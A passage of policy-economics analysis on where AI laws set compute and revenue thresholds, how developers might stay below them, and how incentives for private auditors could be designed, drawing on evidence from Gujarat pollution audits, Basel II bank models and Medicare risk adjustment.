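Kaplow's model shows where a regulator should set q_E, the output above which firms are regulated. Firms sell the same product at a fixed price, p. Producing a quantity q costs a firm γc(q), where γ is lower for more productive firms, and each extra unit costs more than the last. The regulator can see how much a firm produces but not its γ. Each unit harms outsiders by h_N if the firm is unregulated and by a smaller amount, h_R, if it is regulated. A regulated firm also pays a fixed compliance cost, K, plus k for each unit.

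The most productive firms stay well above the threshold, q_E, and accept regulation because shrinking would cost them more than complying. Moderately productive firms produce exactly q_E, though many would produce more if they could do so unregulated. The least productive firms produce less than q_E and can ignore the rule.

If the regulator raises the threshold slightly, some regulated firms shrink to the new exempt level. A firm at the margin gains nothing from this, since the compliance costs it saves equal the profit it gives up. The only change for society is therefore in the harm to outsiders, which falls if

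h_R × q_R > h_N × q_E,

where q_R is what the firm produced under regulation.

Suppose regulated output does $2 of harm per unit and exempt output does $5. A regulated firm that makes 100 units does $200 of harm. If it cuts output to 30 units to qualify for the exemption, it does $150 of harm, and outsiders are better off. If it only has to cut output to 60 units, it does $300 of harm, and outsiders are worse off.

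Firms already producing at the threshold also expand when it rises. For the most productive of them, the profit on an extra unit may exceed the $5 of harm it causes. The least productive make almost no profit on it, so society loses nearly $5. If some firms remain above the threshold, the best threshold is the one at which the effects of shrinking and expanding cancel out.

The costs K and k affect this calculation only by influencing which firms are at the margin. A fixed compliance cost is a heavier burden on small firms, but Kaplow shows that this usual argument for exempting them isn't enough. If unregulated output is harmful enough, the best policy is to exempt nobody, however expensive compliance is. Some small firms will close, which will also end the harm they did.

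### Why small firms may do more than their share of harm

In the model, exempt firms do more harm per unit because they don't have to use the safer method, and the exemption keeps some firms in business that would have closed under regulation. Kaplow adds that fines and lawsuits may deter small firms less, because they have few assets to lose and little reputation to protect. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) found a large increase in the number of small companies in hazardous industries where firms could be sued. Regulators often exempt the firms least able to pay for the damage they cause, even though economists often justify regulation by citing firms' inability to pay.

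The same problem arises in AI. People harmed by an exempt developer's model can still sue, but a startup with $20 million in assets that caused $1 billion of damage could pay for at most 2% of it.

### What a tax on exempt output would change

A state could try to correct for the exemption by taxing exempt output. Kaplow finds that if some firms remain regulated and pay no tax, the best rate is below the full $5 of harm per unit and may even be zero. An exempt firm that pays $5 a unit bears the whole cost of its harm. If the tax leads it to grow and accept regulation instead, it does $2 of harm per unit and pays nothing for it.

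The problem disappears if the state taxes regulated output too, at $2 a unit. Suppose compliance costs $100 plus $1 a unit. Accepting regulation saves a firm $3 of tax on each unit, or $2 after the extra compliance cost, so the firm gains if it makes more than 50 units. Society also gains from regulating firms above 50 units, because the taxes equal the harm. (This ignores any change in how much the firm produces.) The state then needs no threshold and can leave firms to decide whether to be regulated, as Kaplow (2013) put it in an earlier draft of *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions and Corrective Taxes*.

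This is about the strongest theoretical case for an opt-out. To apply it, a regulator would need a good estimate of the harm per unit from both regulated and unregulated firms, which nobody has for frontier AI.

### Where AI laws draw the line

AI laws measure size by money or by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Law or proposal | Training compute above | Size of the firm |
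|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois (heavier duties) | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500m in the previous calendar year |
| EU AI Act (models presumed to pose systemic risk) | 10²⁵ | No test |
| Anthropic's framework | 10²⁵ | AI revenue above $500m a year, or AI research and development above $1bn a year |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developers | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $50m and AI development spending of at least $1bn, over 36 months |
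| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developers | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $5bn and AI development spending of at least $10bn, over 36 months |

In the three states, a developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold still has some lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents. Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) in June. By October it was showing members of Congress a draft bill based on the framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the financial tests as part of the framework, so the bill's wording may differ. Representative Obernolte introduced a competing bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July.

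Firms in Kaplow's model take the threshold as given, but real firms can lobby to move it. California's SB 53 originally set the revenue threshold at $100 million. Legislators raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Any frontier developer with revenue between those figures escaped the heavier duties without shrinking. Legislators also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer.

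### Who could stay below the revenue line?

Few developers would gain by deliberately keeping their revenue below $500 million. One with revenue of $510 million would have to turn away more than $10 million of sales, and would gain only if the profit on those sales was less than the cost of its safety framework, reports and, in Illinois, audit. Delaying sales might be cheaper than refusing them. The state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer could move a large contract from December to January and put off the heavier duties for a year. The FRONTIER Act's 36-month window would make this much less useful.

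Splitting the company would not bring a developer below the revenue threshold either, unless the owners gave up control of one part. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates, meaning any company that controls it, that it controls, or that has the same controlling owner. Illinois and New York have materially identical tests, according to Latham & Watkins.

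The larger gap is for developers funded by investors rather than sales. A company that spends $3 billion a year on research and sells nothing could train one of the world's most capable models and still avoid the heavier state duties. Anthropic's version would cover it, because spending alone is enough. The FRONTIER Act would not treat it as a large developer, because that bill requires both spending and revenue.

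A revenue threshold can also cover the wrong firms. Curl (2025) points out in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that Airbnb extensively uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. SB 53 appears to count the compute used to train the original model as well as any used for later fine-tuning (further training for a particular job). If Airbnb fine-tuned a large enough Qwen model for customer service, it could legally become a large frontier developer. Counting only revenue from AI, as Anthropic suggests, would probably avoid this.

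### Who could stay below the compute line?

Leading developers could not easily stay below 10²⁶ operations, because a rival that trained a larger model might well produce a better one. But many other developers are below that threshold only because they can't afford to cross it. Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A developer with that little compute may get the exemption without changing anything, which is another example of selection on levels.

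A developer can offer a powerful model without doing much training itself by fine-tuning another company's model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If regulators ignored the original training, a company that fine-tuned someone else's frontier model would fall far below any compute threshold. Counting the original training solves this problem in principle, but Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it used for Qwen, so a company building on Qwen and its regulator may not know whether the company is above the threshold.

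Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, is harder to deal with. Curl warns that a developer could train a large model and release only a distilled version that falls below the compute threshold. The larger model would still make it a frontier developer under SB 53, but it might not have to publish a transparency report on the version that people use. If it had distilled another company's model instead, it might have no obligations under the law. Curl suggests that California may have to count the larger model's compute toward the distilled model's total.

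Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it do more computation on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the existing compute thresholds do not account for this at all.

Techniques for fitting the same abilities into a smaller model matter for Kaplow's result about firms that shrink to avoid regulation. A developer that avoids SB 53 by training a weaker model may reduce the danger by more than the law's paperwork would have, but one that uses these techniques avoids the law without reducing the danger.

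### Can capable models now be made below the line?

Most models probably fall below the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute, but the evidence on the European threshold of 10²⁵ is less clear. According to Crowell & Moring, only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ in July 2026. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, came close to OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training compute.

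Open-weight models have also stayed close to the frontier. DeepSeek's own researchers put its V4 model, released in April 2026, three to six months behind the best models, though ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* put the gap wider. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. These comparisons show that developers with fewer resources can soon reproduce frontier abilities. But they measure performance, not compute, so they don't show which of the models are below either threshold.

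There are theoretical reasons to expect more of this. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) models AI development with diminishing returns to scale, so the advantage of very large models over cheaper ones shrinks over time. It concludes that restricting total compute may not keep frontier abilities out of many hands. Better algorithms have a similar effect. If a dangerous ability took 10²⁶ operations to produce in 2025 and the requirement halved every year, it would take about 6 × 10²⁴ by 2029, below even the European threshold.

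The number of models above a fixed threshold will grow. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold can become too strict, because it covers more and more models that are well behind the frontier, and at the same time too lenient, because models below it gain abilities that once worried legislators. How much this matters depends on the danger. A model that is a year behind may be fairly harmless if defenders with newer models can stop attacks made with it, but an old model's help with building a biological weapon could be just as deadly as a new one's.

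The FRONTIER Act would require officials to take account of more efficient algorithms, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but would only let them raise it. California's legislature acknowledged in its law that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page describes a yearly review of the law's definitions, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The department can recommend changes in either direction, but only the legislature can make them.

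### Why legislators use thresholds anyway

A threshold costs very little to run. A regulator can often check a developer's revenue from its accounts, without the site visits that OSHA makes before it admits a workplace to its voluntary programme. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website, argues that compute is currently the best measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. A developer planning a training run can estimate how much compute it will use far more reliably than it can predict what the finished model will be able to do, so a compute threshold lets it tell in advance whether the law will apply.

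Outside verification is difficult in practice. To find models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of compute, Epoch AI has had to look for lesser-known models whose test scores match those of models known to exceed that threshold. A regulator with the power to demand records could do better, at least with developers it can reach.

The main alternatives would lose some of these advantages. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed regulating large developers as companies, whatever their models' size, because rules based on a model's features may quickly go out of date. This would cover a distilled model from a large developer but not a dangerous one from a small company. Anthropic suggests that governments may eventually need a threshold based on capability. That would address the danger more directly, but somebody would have to test small developers' models to find out which were exempt, so the exemption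 would no longer be cheap. A regulator could limit the expense by testing only models below the compute threshold whose public scores come close to those of models above it.

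## Who checks that exempt firms meet the alternative standard?

Under most current AI laws and proposals, a developer chooses and pays the private body that checks it. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat also chose and paid their pollution auditors, who wrongly passed about 29% of readings. Changing who chose, paid and rechecked the auditors cut false passes by about 80%. German banks that used their own risk models to calculate their capital requirements understated their risks, even though supervisors had approved the models. California's new rules for AI auditors forbid some conflicts of interest but still let the developer choose the auditor.

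### Firms that only pretend

The earlier participation rule, R + c − a > 0, assumed that a firm that joined really met the alternative standard. A firm can also join and pretend. Let k be the part of a that goes on the check itself, such as fees and paperwork. A firm that pretends pays only k. With probability q, the check exposes it. It then loses the reward, has to meet the default obligation after all, and pays a penalty, F. Its expected gain from pretending is

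(1 − q)(R + c) − k − qF.

A firm does better to meet the standard than to pretend when

q(R + c + F) > a − k.

The left side is what it expects to lose by pretending, and the right side is what it saves.

In the earlier levy example, a $50 million rebate attracted firm A, which already met the standard, and firm B, which spent $40 million to meet it. Firm C would have had to spend $150 million, so it stayed out. Suppose the check costs $5 million, exposes 10% of firms that pretend to meet the standard, and carries no penalty beyond the lost rebate. Pretending is worth $40 million to both B and C. C joins without meeting the standard, and B gives up its improvements because honest membership is worth only $10 million. The state ends up paying rebates that don't reduce harm.

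To keep C out, the state could raise the penalty to $400 million, or catch half of all pretenders and set the penalty at $40 million. If the penalty were only $3 million, the largest fine in the New York and Illinois AI laws, the state would have to catch 85% of them.

Better detection is safer than a huge penalty, because checks sometimes fail honest firms. If a check wrongly fails 5% of them, the $400 million penalty costs each honest firm an expected $22.5 million, including the lost rebate. B would stay out, and only A, which changes nothing, would join. With the $40 million penalty, the expected cost falls to $4.5 million, and B would still join and improve.

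### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court set up a system of private environmental audits in 1996. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured its pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could not audit the same plant for more than three years running. If an auditor filed inaccurate reports, the regulator could decertify it and void its reports on other plants. Ball's proposal for AI contains a similar collective penalty.

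None of this made the reports reliable. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, when a proper one cost about $800 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator at 473 plants. They randomly put about half of the plants under a new system with four changes:

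- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks earned up to $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

The researchers also rechecked some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported only 7% of plants as over the limit for airborne particles, but 59% were over it when rechecked. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would satisfy the regulator without looking suspiciously good.

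Across all pollutants, the new system cut the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as legal from about 29% to 5%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from recruiting more honest auditors.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the comparison group. A few very dirty comparison plants account for part of that difference, which falls to 0.11 when the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about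 10% of the plants.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The changes also seem to depend on each other, because a plant could bribe its assigned auditor if nobody rechecked the audits, and auditors could still win clients with a reputation for leniency if they were not assigned at random. The regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes.

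An AI regulator would find the rechecks hardest to copy, because two competent teams that test the same AI model may disagree in good faith, whereas their measurements of the same chimney should be similar. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the settings of the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). A regulator could still recheck simpler facts, such as whether an evaluator ran the tests it described, had the access it reported, and got results that another team could reproduce with the same model and settings.

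### Banks that measured their own risk

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Under the older international rules, regulators put loans into broad categories and set a flat capital charge for each. The Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks either stay with a standard approach or use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of default. Banks that used their own models needed more capital for riskier loans. They also needed an expensive risk management system, so only the largest banks chose this option.

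Banks eventually had to move all their loans to the new approach, but supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this staggered approval to compare banks' estimates for the same borrower. Two banks might lend to the same company when only one had approval for the model that covered its loan. Both estimated the company's chance of defaulting within a year, but only the bank with approval had to hold capital based on its estimate.

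For the same company in the same year, banks' risk estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital requirements than when they did not. At a typical level of risk, this reduced the capital requirement by about an eighth to a sixth. Actual losses on the loans with lower estimates were similar to or higher than those on the other loans. If regulators had used actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates, banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the loans under their own models, an increase of 76%. An earlier version of the paper by Behn and colleagues found that the models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

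The banks charged higher interest on these loans, so they seem to have known the loans were risky. The gap was also larger at banks that were short of capital and had more to gain from a low risk estimate. But Behn and colleagues found no significant drop in the estimate when an existing loan moved to the new approach, so banks do not appear to have lowered the estimates on their old loans. The worst errors were in loans made in the year after the reform. The models probably became less accurate once they determined the capital charge, because banks then had a reason to make loans whose risk the models underestimated.

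Advance approval by a supervisor did not prevent this. A large bank could have more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and the supervisor could not easily tell honest errors from those made to benefit the bank. The banks that opted in increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others, so the reward went to the largest banks at the expense of smaller ones.

The EU's Code of Practice for AI gives developers similar discretion, since each signer sets its own limit on acceptable risk and assesses its own models against that limit. Behn and colleagues could compare predictions with thousands of actual defaults, whereas AI catastrophes are too rare for that comparison. But the Code makes signers forecast when their models will reach the next tier of risk. The AI Office could compare those forecasts with what happened, and look more closely at a developer whose errors were always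 in its favour.

### Certifiers that compete for clients

Ball has pointed to the Alternative Investment Market (AIM), the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies, as a working example of competition among private regulators. A company can join AIM only if it hires a nominated adviser, a private firm that confirms the company meets the admission rules, oversees it afterwards and reports breaches to the exchange. The company chooses and pays the adviser.

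The evidence on these advisers is mixed. *Post-listing performance and private sector regulation* (Gerakos, Lang and Maffett, 2013) found that AIM companies earned lower returns and failed more often than companies on traditionally regulated exchanges. *IPO Survival in a Reputational Market* (Espenlaub, Khurshed and Mohamed, 2012) found that AIM companies survived at rates broadly comparable to those of newly listed companies in North America. It also found that companies with reputable advisers survived about two years longer than those with other advisers. This could mean that reputable advisers supervised their clients better, or that they accepted only sound clients. In the second case, the advisers did not improve the companies, and weaker companies went to less reputable advisers.

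Investors on AIM lose their own money when an adviser approves a bad company, so they have a reason to care who the adviser is. An AI scheme would lack this advantage, because the people a model might harm often have no dealings with its developer and no say in who certifies it.

Ball has also mentioned the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that supervises American brokers, as a successful standard-setter outside government. But FINRA is close to a monopoly, so it is poor evidence for competition among such bodies. If it works well, that may be partly because brokers cannot move to a more lenient rival. In a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark recommends a single body of this kind for AI, funded by the industry and run by a board with independent directors and a seat for every member firm. Firms could then no longer look for a lenient certifier,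 but they would help to govern their own regulator. Mark accepts that the industry might capture such a body but argues that firms already influence policy through private lobbying.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer loses money if it approves a careless developer and something goes wrong, whereas a certifier may gain clients by being lenient. Insurance works best for harms that insurers can estimate and afford to cover, and they may be able to do neither for the largest AI catastrophes.

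### How to pay a private regulator

A state could also pay the private regulators, on terms that reward thoroughness. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which every AI developer must have a private regulator. Each regulator chooses whether to invest in good tests, and developers see that choice before they decide whether to work safely. In the most interesting case, they work safely only if the regulator has invested in good tests.

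In the model, paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch fails. Good regulators deter unsafe work, so they catch nobody and earn no bounties to cover the cost of their tests. They then stop investing in tests, and developers go back to working unsafely.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator a fixed amount, g, and taking it back if the regulator misses an unsafe developer. They call this a vigilant incentive. Let r_h be the profit of a good regulator before this payment, r_l the higher profit of a lax one, and p_l the chance that a lax one catches a given unsafe developer. A good regulator's clients work safely, so it keeps the payment and earns r_h + g. A lax regulator oversees two unsafe developers and keeps the payment only if it catches both, so it expects to earn r_l + g·p_l². The regulator therefore invests when

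g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²).

If good tests cost $1 million more per developer and a lax regulator never catches anyone, the state has to pay just over $1 million per developer. If a lax regulator would catch half of them anyway, the figure rises to $1.33 million, because the lax regulator keeps the payment a quarter of the time.

In the model, a very high payment g makes regulators invest even where the risk is low, and they then slow down developers whose speed would have been worth the danger. In simulations, some regulators also stopped investing once all the developers had become safe, which let unsafe work return.

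The scheme depends on the state finding out what a regulator missed. In AI, the state might learn this only after a disaster, when taking back a fee would be a trivial punishment. Random rechecks, as in Gujarat, would expose failures earlier. The model also matches developers with regulators instead of letting developers look for the most lenient one. If developers could choose, a strict regulator might lose its clients even if the state still paid it.

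### What California's rules cover

California regulates AI auditors through two laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 covers everyone who audits a developer's systems for compliance with state law. SB 813 makes such an audit relevant evidence in court and adds an optional higher status for auditors, the independent verification organisation (IVO).

From January 2029, AB 1405 will allow only registered auditors to do this work, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. An auditor may not take a job if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It may not evaluate its own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the developer for what is being audited. Its report must describe the results, the limits of the audit, any fixes, and whether the developer followed its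 own safety standards. The auditor must keep its records for ten years. The state can investigate alleged violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

These duties resemble Gujarat's original safeguards more than the four changes that made those safeguards work. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

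| Scheme | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who checks the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, rarely |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
| Basel II, own models | The bank assesses itself | The bank | A supervisor, who approves each model |
| AIM | The company | The company | The stock exchange |
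| California's 2026 laws | The developer | The developer | A state agency, which can investigate alleged violations |

An auditor's hope of future work is the hardest conflict of interest to ban. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has gaps in its check on evaluators' employment. The check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard cannot stop a developer from using future access to its models as leverage. AB 1405's 12-month rule covers some recent jobs, and its general ban on conflicting interests probably covers a pending job offer. But every auditor that a developer pays has an interest in being hired again, and treating that interest as a conflict would disqualify almost everyone who could do the work.

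The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. A 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools seems to have been too narrow to have much effect on employers. California's laws are open to the same criticism, because the audits they cover examine whether a developer has the controls that state law requires. An audit could overlook a danger that no state law mentions, and the developer could still show that audit to a court.

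The state can still improve on this when it publishes the criteria for becoming an IVO, which it must do by 1 May 2027. An IVO will then have to report each year on its methods, its governance and the funding that bears on its independence. The criteria could also require IVOs to hand over their test records for random rechecks, and those records should exist because of the ten-year rule. *AI Gatekeepers* (2026) suggests modelling accreditation and independence rules on those for the EU's notified bodies, private firms that check certain products before sale. It also proposes that checkers publish their methods and standards in aggregate, with a short certificate or score for each system. That would let outsiders spot a checker with weak tests without exposing a developer's secrets.

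Stopping developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators would be a bigger change. Anthropic's framework for federal law calls for pooled funding of evaluators and safeguards against shopping for lenient ones, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Pooled funding with random assignment would come close to the first two changes in Gujarat. Random assignment would be harder with so few qualified evaluators, some of which may lack the expertise for a particular model, but the state could choose at random from those that have it.

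### When a certificate lapses or goes out of date

A firm that stops meeting the standard should lose its exempt status, but this may be a weak punishment. Suppose a firm that only pretends to meet the standard receives $50 million a year and has a 20% chance each year of losing its status before that year's payment. On average it collects four payments, or $200 million, before the state catches it. If it can keep that money, losing only future rewards will not deter it.

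Fathom wants states to withdraw certificates from models that fall below the standard and licences from IVOs that lose their independence. Revoking a licence is harder, because the IVO's honest clients would suddenly have no valid certificate. A short grace period in which they could go to another IVO would protect them and make officials less afraid to revoke licences. It should not cover clients that knew about the IVO's failures. California's agency has until the same May deadline to publish its procedures for suspending and terminating IVOs.

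The law also has to specify when a model must be certified for its developer to be protected. A developer might release an open-weight model while it is certified, lose the certificate in June, and face a claim over an injury in July. Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, the developer would have had no protection because the model wasn't certified at the time of the injury. A rule based on the release date would have protected the developer even if it had learned of the danger between the release and the injury and warned nobody. The date matters less under the signed law because a court can decide how much weight an old audit deserves.

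A developer can also keep its certificate honestly while the standard falls behind the technology. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to a system with tools, and then to several AI agents working together. A certificate for a chatbot is therefore weak evidence about the same model once it can browse the web and spend money. SB 813 could worsen this problem because it requires the state to let developers reuse earlier audits that met substantially similar requirements. A reviewer must first check the earlier audit for gaps, but if that audit used old tests, it may have left out things nobody knew how to test at the time.

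Certificates could expire automatically after a fixed period, or whenever a developer gives a model important new abilities. Repeated checks cost more, and if the reward is as small as it is under SB 813, many developers will stop paying for them. But automatic expiry would require the developer to show that its certificate still fits the product, rather than relying on the regulator to notice when it doesn't.

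## How can the reward be set so that it does not go to firms that change nothing?

To avoid rewarding any firm that changes nothing, a state would need to know what each firm would have done without the reward. It can estimate this from the firm's past behaviour, other firms' behaviour or traits that officials can observe. It can also offer firms a choice of terms that leads them to reveal what they would have done. All of these methods still reward some firms that change nothing, and several give firms new ways to get the reward without changing.

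### What better targeting is worth

In the earlier levy example, society gained $60 million from a $50 million rebate. Firm A, which already met the safety standard, took the rebate, and so did firm B. Firm C did not, although it could have avoided $300 million of harm by spending $150 million.

The state could instead offer every firm $150 million, which would just cover C's costs (assuming C joins when it breaks even). Or it could pay each firm only what that firm needs in order to change, which is nothing for A, $40 million for B and $150 million for C.

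| | $150m for everyone | $0, $40m and $150m |
|---|---|---|
| Society's gain from A | −$5m | $0 (A stays out) |
| Society's gain from B | $80m | $80m |
| Society's gain from C | $150m | $150m |
| Total rebates | $450m | $190m |
| Cost of raising them, at 15 cents per dollar | $67.5m | $28.5m |
| Net gain to society | $157.5m | $201.5m |

Under the uniform $150 million rebate, A's whole payment is a windfall and B gets $110 million more than it needs. Society is still much better off than under the $50 million rebate, because C's improvement is worth more than the cost of raising the extra money. The smaller rebate would be better only if raising each public dollar cost society more than about 43 cents on top of the dollar itself. A state that tried only to minimise windfalls would therefore choose the smaller rebate, even though the larger one is better for society here.

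Targeting adds another $44 million. The state raises $260 million less, which saves $39 million, and A no longer spends $5 million proving that it meets the standard.

The state doesn't know which firm is which. If officials ask what the standard would cost, A has an incentive to say $150 million. A's accounts would show what it has spent on safety, but not what it would spend next year without a rebate.

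### Comparing a firm with its own past

The simplest baseline is the firm's own record. If the state pays only for improvements on that record, A gets nothing. But other firms that did the work early also get nothing, while a firm that neglected safety can still be paid for improvements that cost it little. Einav and colleagues cite interviews from the Medicare joint-replacement scheme in which some hospitals said their earlier cost-cutting had left less room for improvement.

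A firm can also make its starting point look worse. If a state announces in March that it will measure progress from this year's figures, a developer that planned to fix a serious weakness in November has a reason to wait until January. The state can prevent this by measuring from a year that ended before it announced the scheme, if reliable figures exist for that year. Britain let industries choose their own reference years for energy targets, so some got credit for improvements they had already made.

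A fixed reference year soon goes out of date in a fast-moving industry, so officials may prefer to compare each year with the one before. This creates what economists call a ratchet effect, in which doing well this year makes next year's target harder. Suppose a developer's safety spending is growing, and it gets a 25% tax credit on each year's increase. An extra dollar this year earns it 25 cents, but also raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which cuts next year's credit by 25 cents. The developer gains only a year's interest on 25 cents, or about 2 cents at an 8% interest rate, so the credit gives it almost no reason to spend the extra dollar.

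### Comparing firms with each other

Measuring firms against an industry average largely avoids the ratchet, because one firm's improvement has little effect on the average. But it pays firms that already did little harm. Suppose officials could measure harm, and firms A, B and C cause $10 million, $130 million and $310 million of it, an average of $150 million. If the state pays a dollar for each dollar of harm below that average, A collects $140 million without changing anything. B cuts its harm to $10 million and collects the same amount. C could also cut its harm to $10 million, but that would cost $150 million and bring in only $140 million, so C does not take part. Society gains $33 million, little more than half the gain from the flat $50 million rebate.

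Frontier AI also has so few developers that each one would affect the average. If there were five, a firm's own result would make up a fifth of its baseline. Officials could compare each firm with only the other four, but those four may have very different products. Medicare's bundle prices mixed a hospital's own past with its region's average, which reduced both problems without solving either.

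### Adjusting for what officials can observe

Officials could also set a different reward for each type of firm, for example by offering more to large developers or to those whose models have dangerous abilities. How well this works depends on how much of the difference between firms these observable traits explain. Einav and colleagues found that hospitals' observable traits explained less than a third of the differences in what they would normally have billed.

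Anyone who can spot the differences that remain can profit from them. The best evidence comes from Medicare Advantage, which lets people in Medicare get their cover from a private insurer. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount for each member. An insurer must accept everyone in its area who applies, but it can influence who applies through its advertising and benefits. Until the early 2000s the payment depended mostly on traits such as age and sex, which explained about 1% of the variation in people's medical costs, so insurers profited by attracting healthy people. From 2004, Medicare phased in a formula that also used some 70 groups of diseases and explained 11% of the variation.

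Brown, Duggan and colleagues (2014), in *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, give a simple example of how insurers could respond. Suppose there are equal numbers of three types of people. A healthy person costs 5, a cancer patient in remission costs 6, and a cancer patient having chemotherapy costs 13. With one payment for everyone, the insurer gets the average, 8, and makes 3 on each healthy member. Under a formula that takes account of cancer, it gets 5 for a healthy person and 9.5 for a cancer patient. It now looks for patients in remission and makes 3.5 on each (before the cost of finding them), so the government overpays by more than before. If the two kinds of cancer patient had cost 7 and 12 instead, the overpayment would have fallen to 2.5. Whether the formula reduces overpayment depends on how much costs vary among people it treats as the same.

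Brown and colleagues then examined survey and claims data on more than 55,000 people from 1994 to 2006, focusing on about 1,500 switches to a private plan. Before the reform, the switchers' risk scores (the formula's prediction of their costs, where 1 is roughly average) were 0.305 lower than those of people who stayed in ordinary Medicare. After it, the gap narrowed by 0.106, as officials had hoped. But the switchers' costs fell by over $1,200 a year relative to those of people with the same score. Before the reform, switchers had cost Medicare $2,847 a year less than stayers, and that difference hardly changed because the two effects offset each other.

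Insurers seem to have found the formula's errors. For instance, the formula put breast, prostate and colorectal cancer in one group, although treating breast cancer costs about $1,900 a year less than treating prostate cancer. After the reform, women in that group became more likely to join private plans, but men did not.

Brown and colleagues found no evidence that the reform reduced overpayments on balance. In a 2011 working paper, they had made the stronger claim that overpayments rose, and put the total at $30 billion in 2006. The published estimates also point to a rise, but they rest on several assumptions, including that death rates can stand in for medical costs. Medicare was also raising its payments to private insurers in those years, which makes the formula's effect harder to isolate. Brown and colleagues cite another study that found selection weakened in 2007 and 2008. They suggest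 that the higher payments had by then made almost everyone profitable to insure, so insurers had less reason to be choosy.

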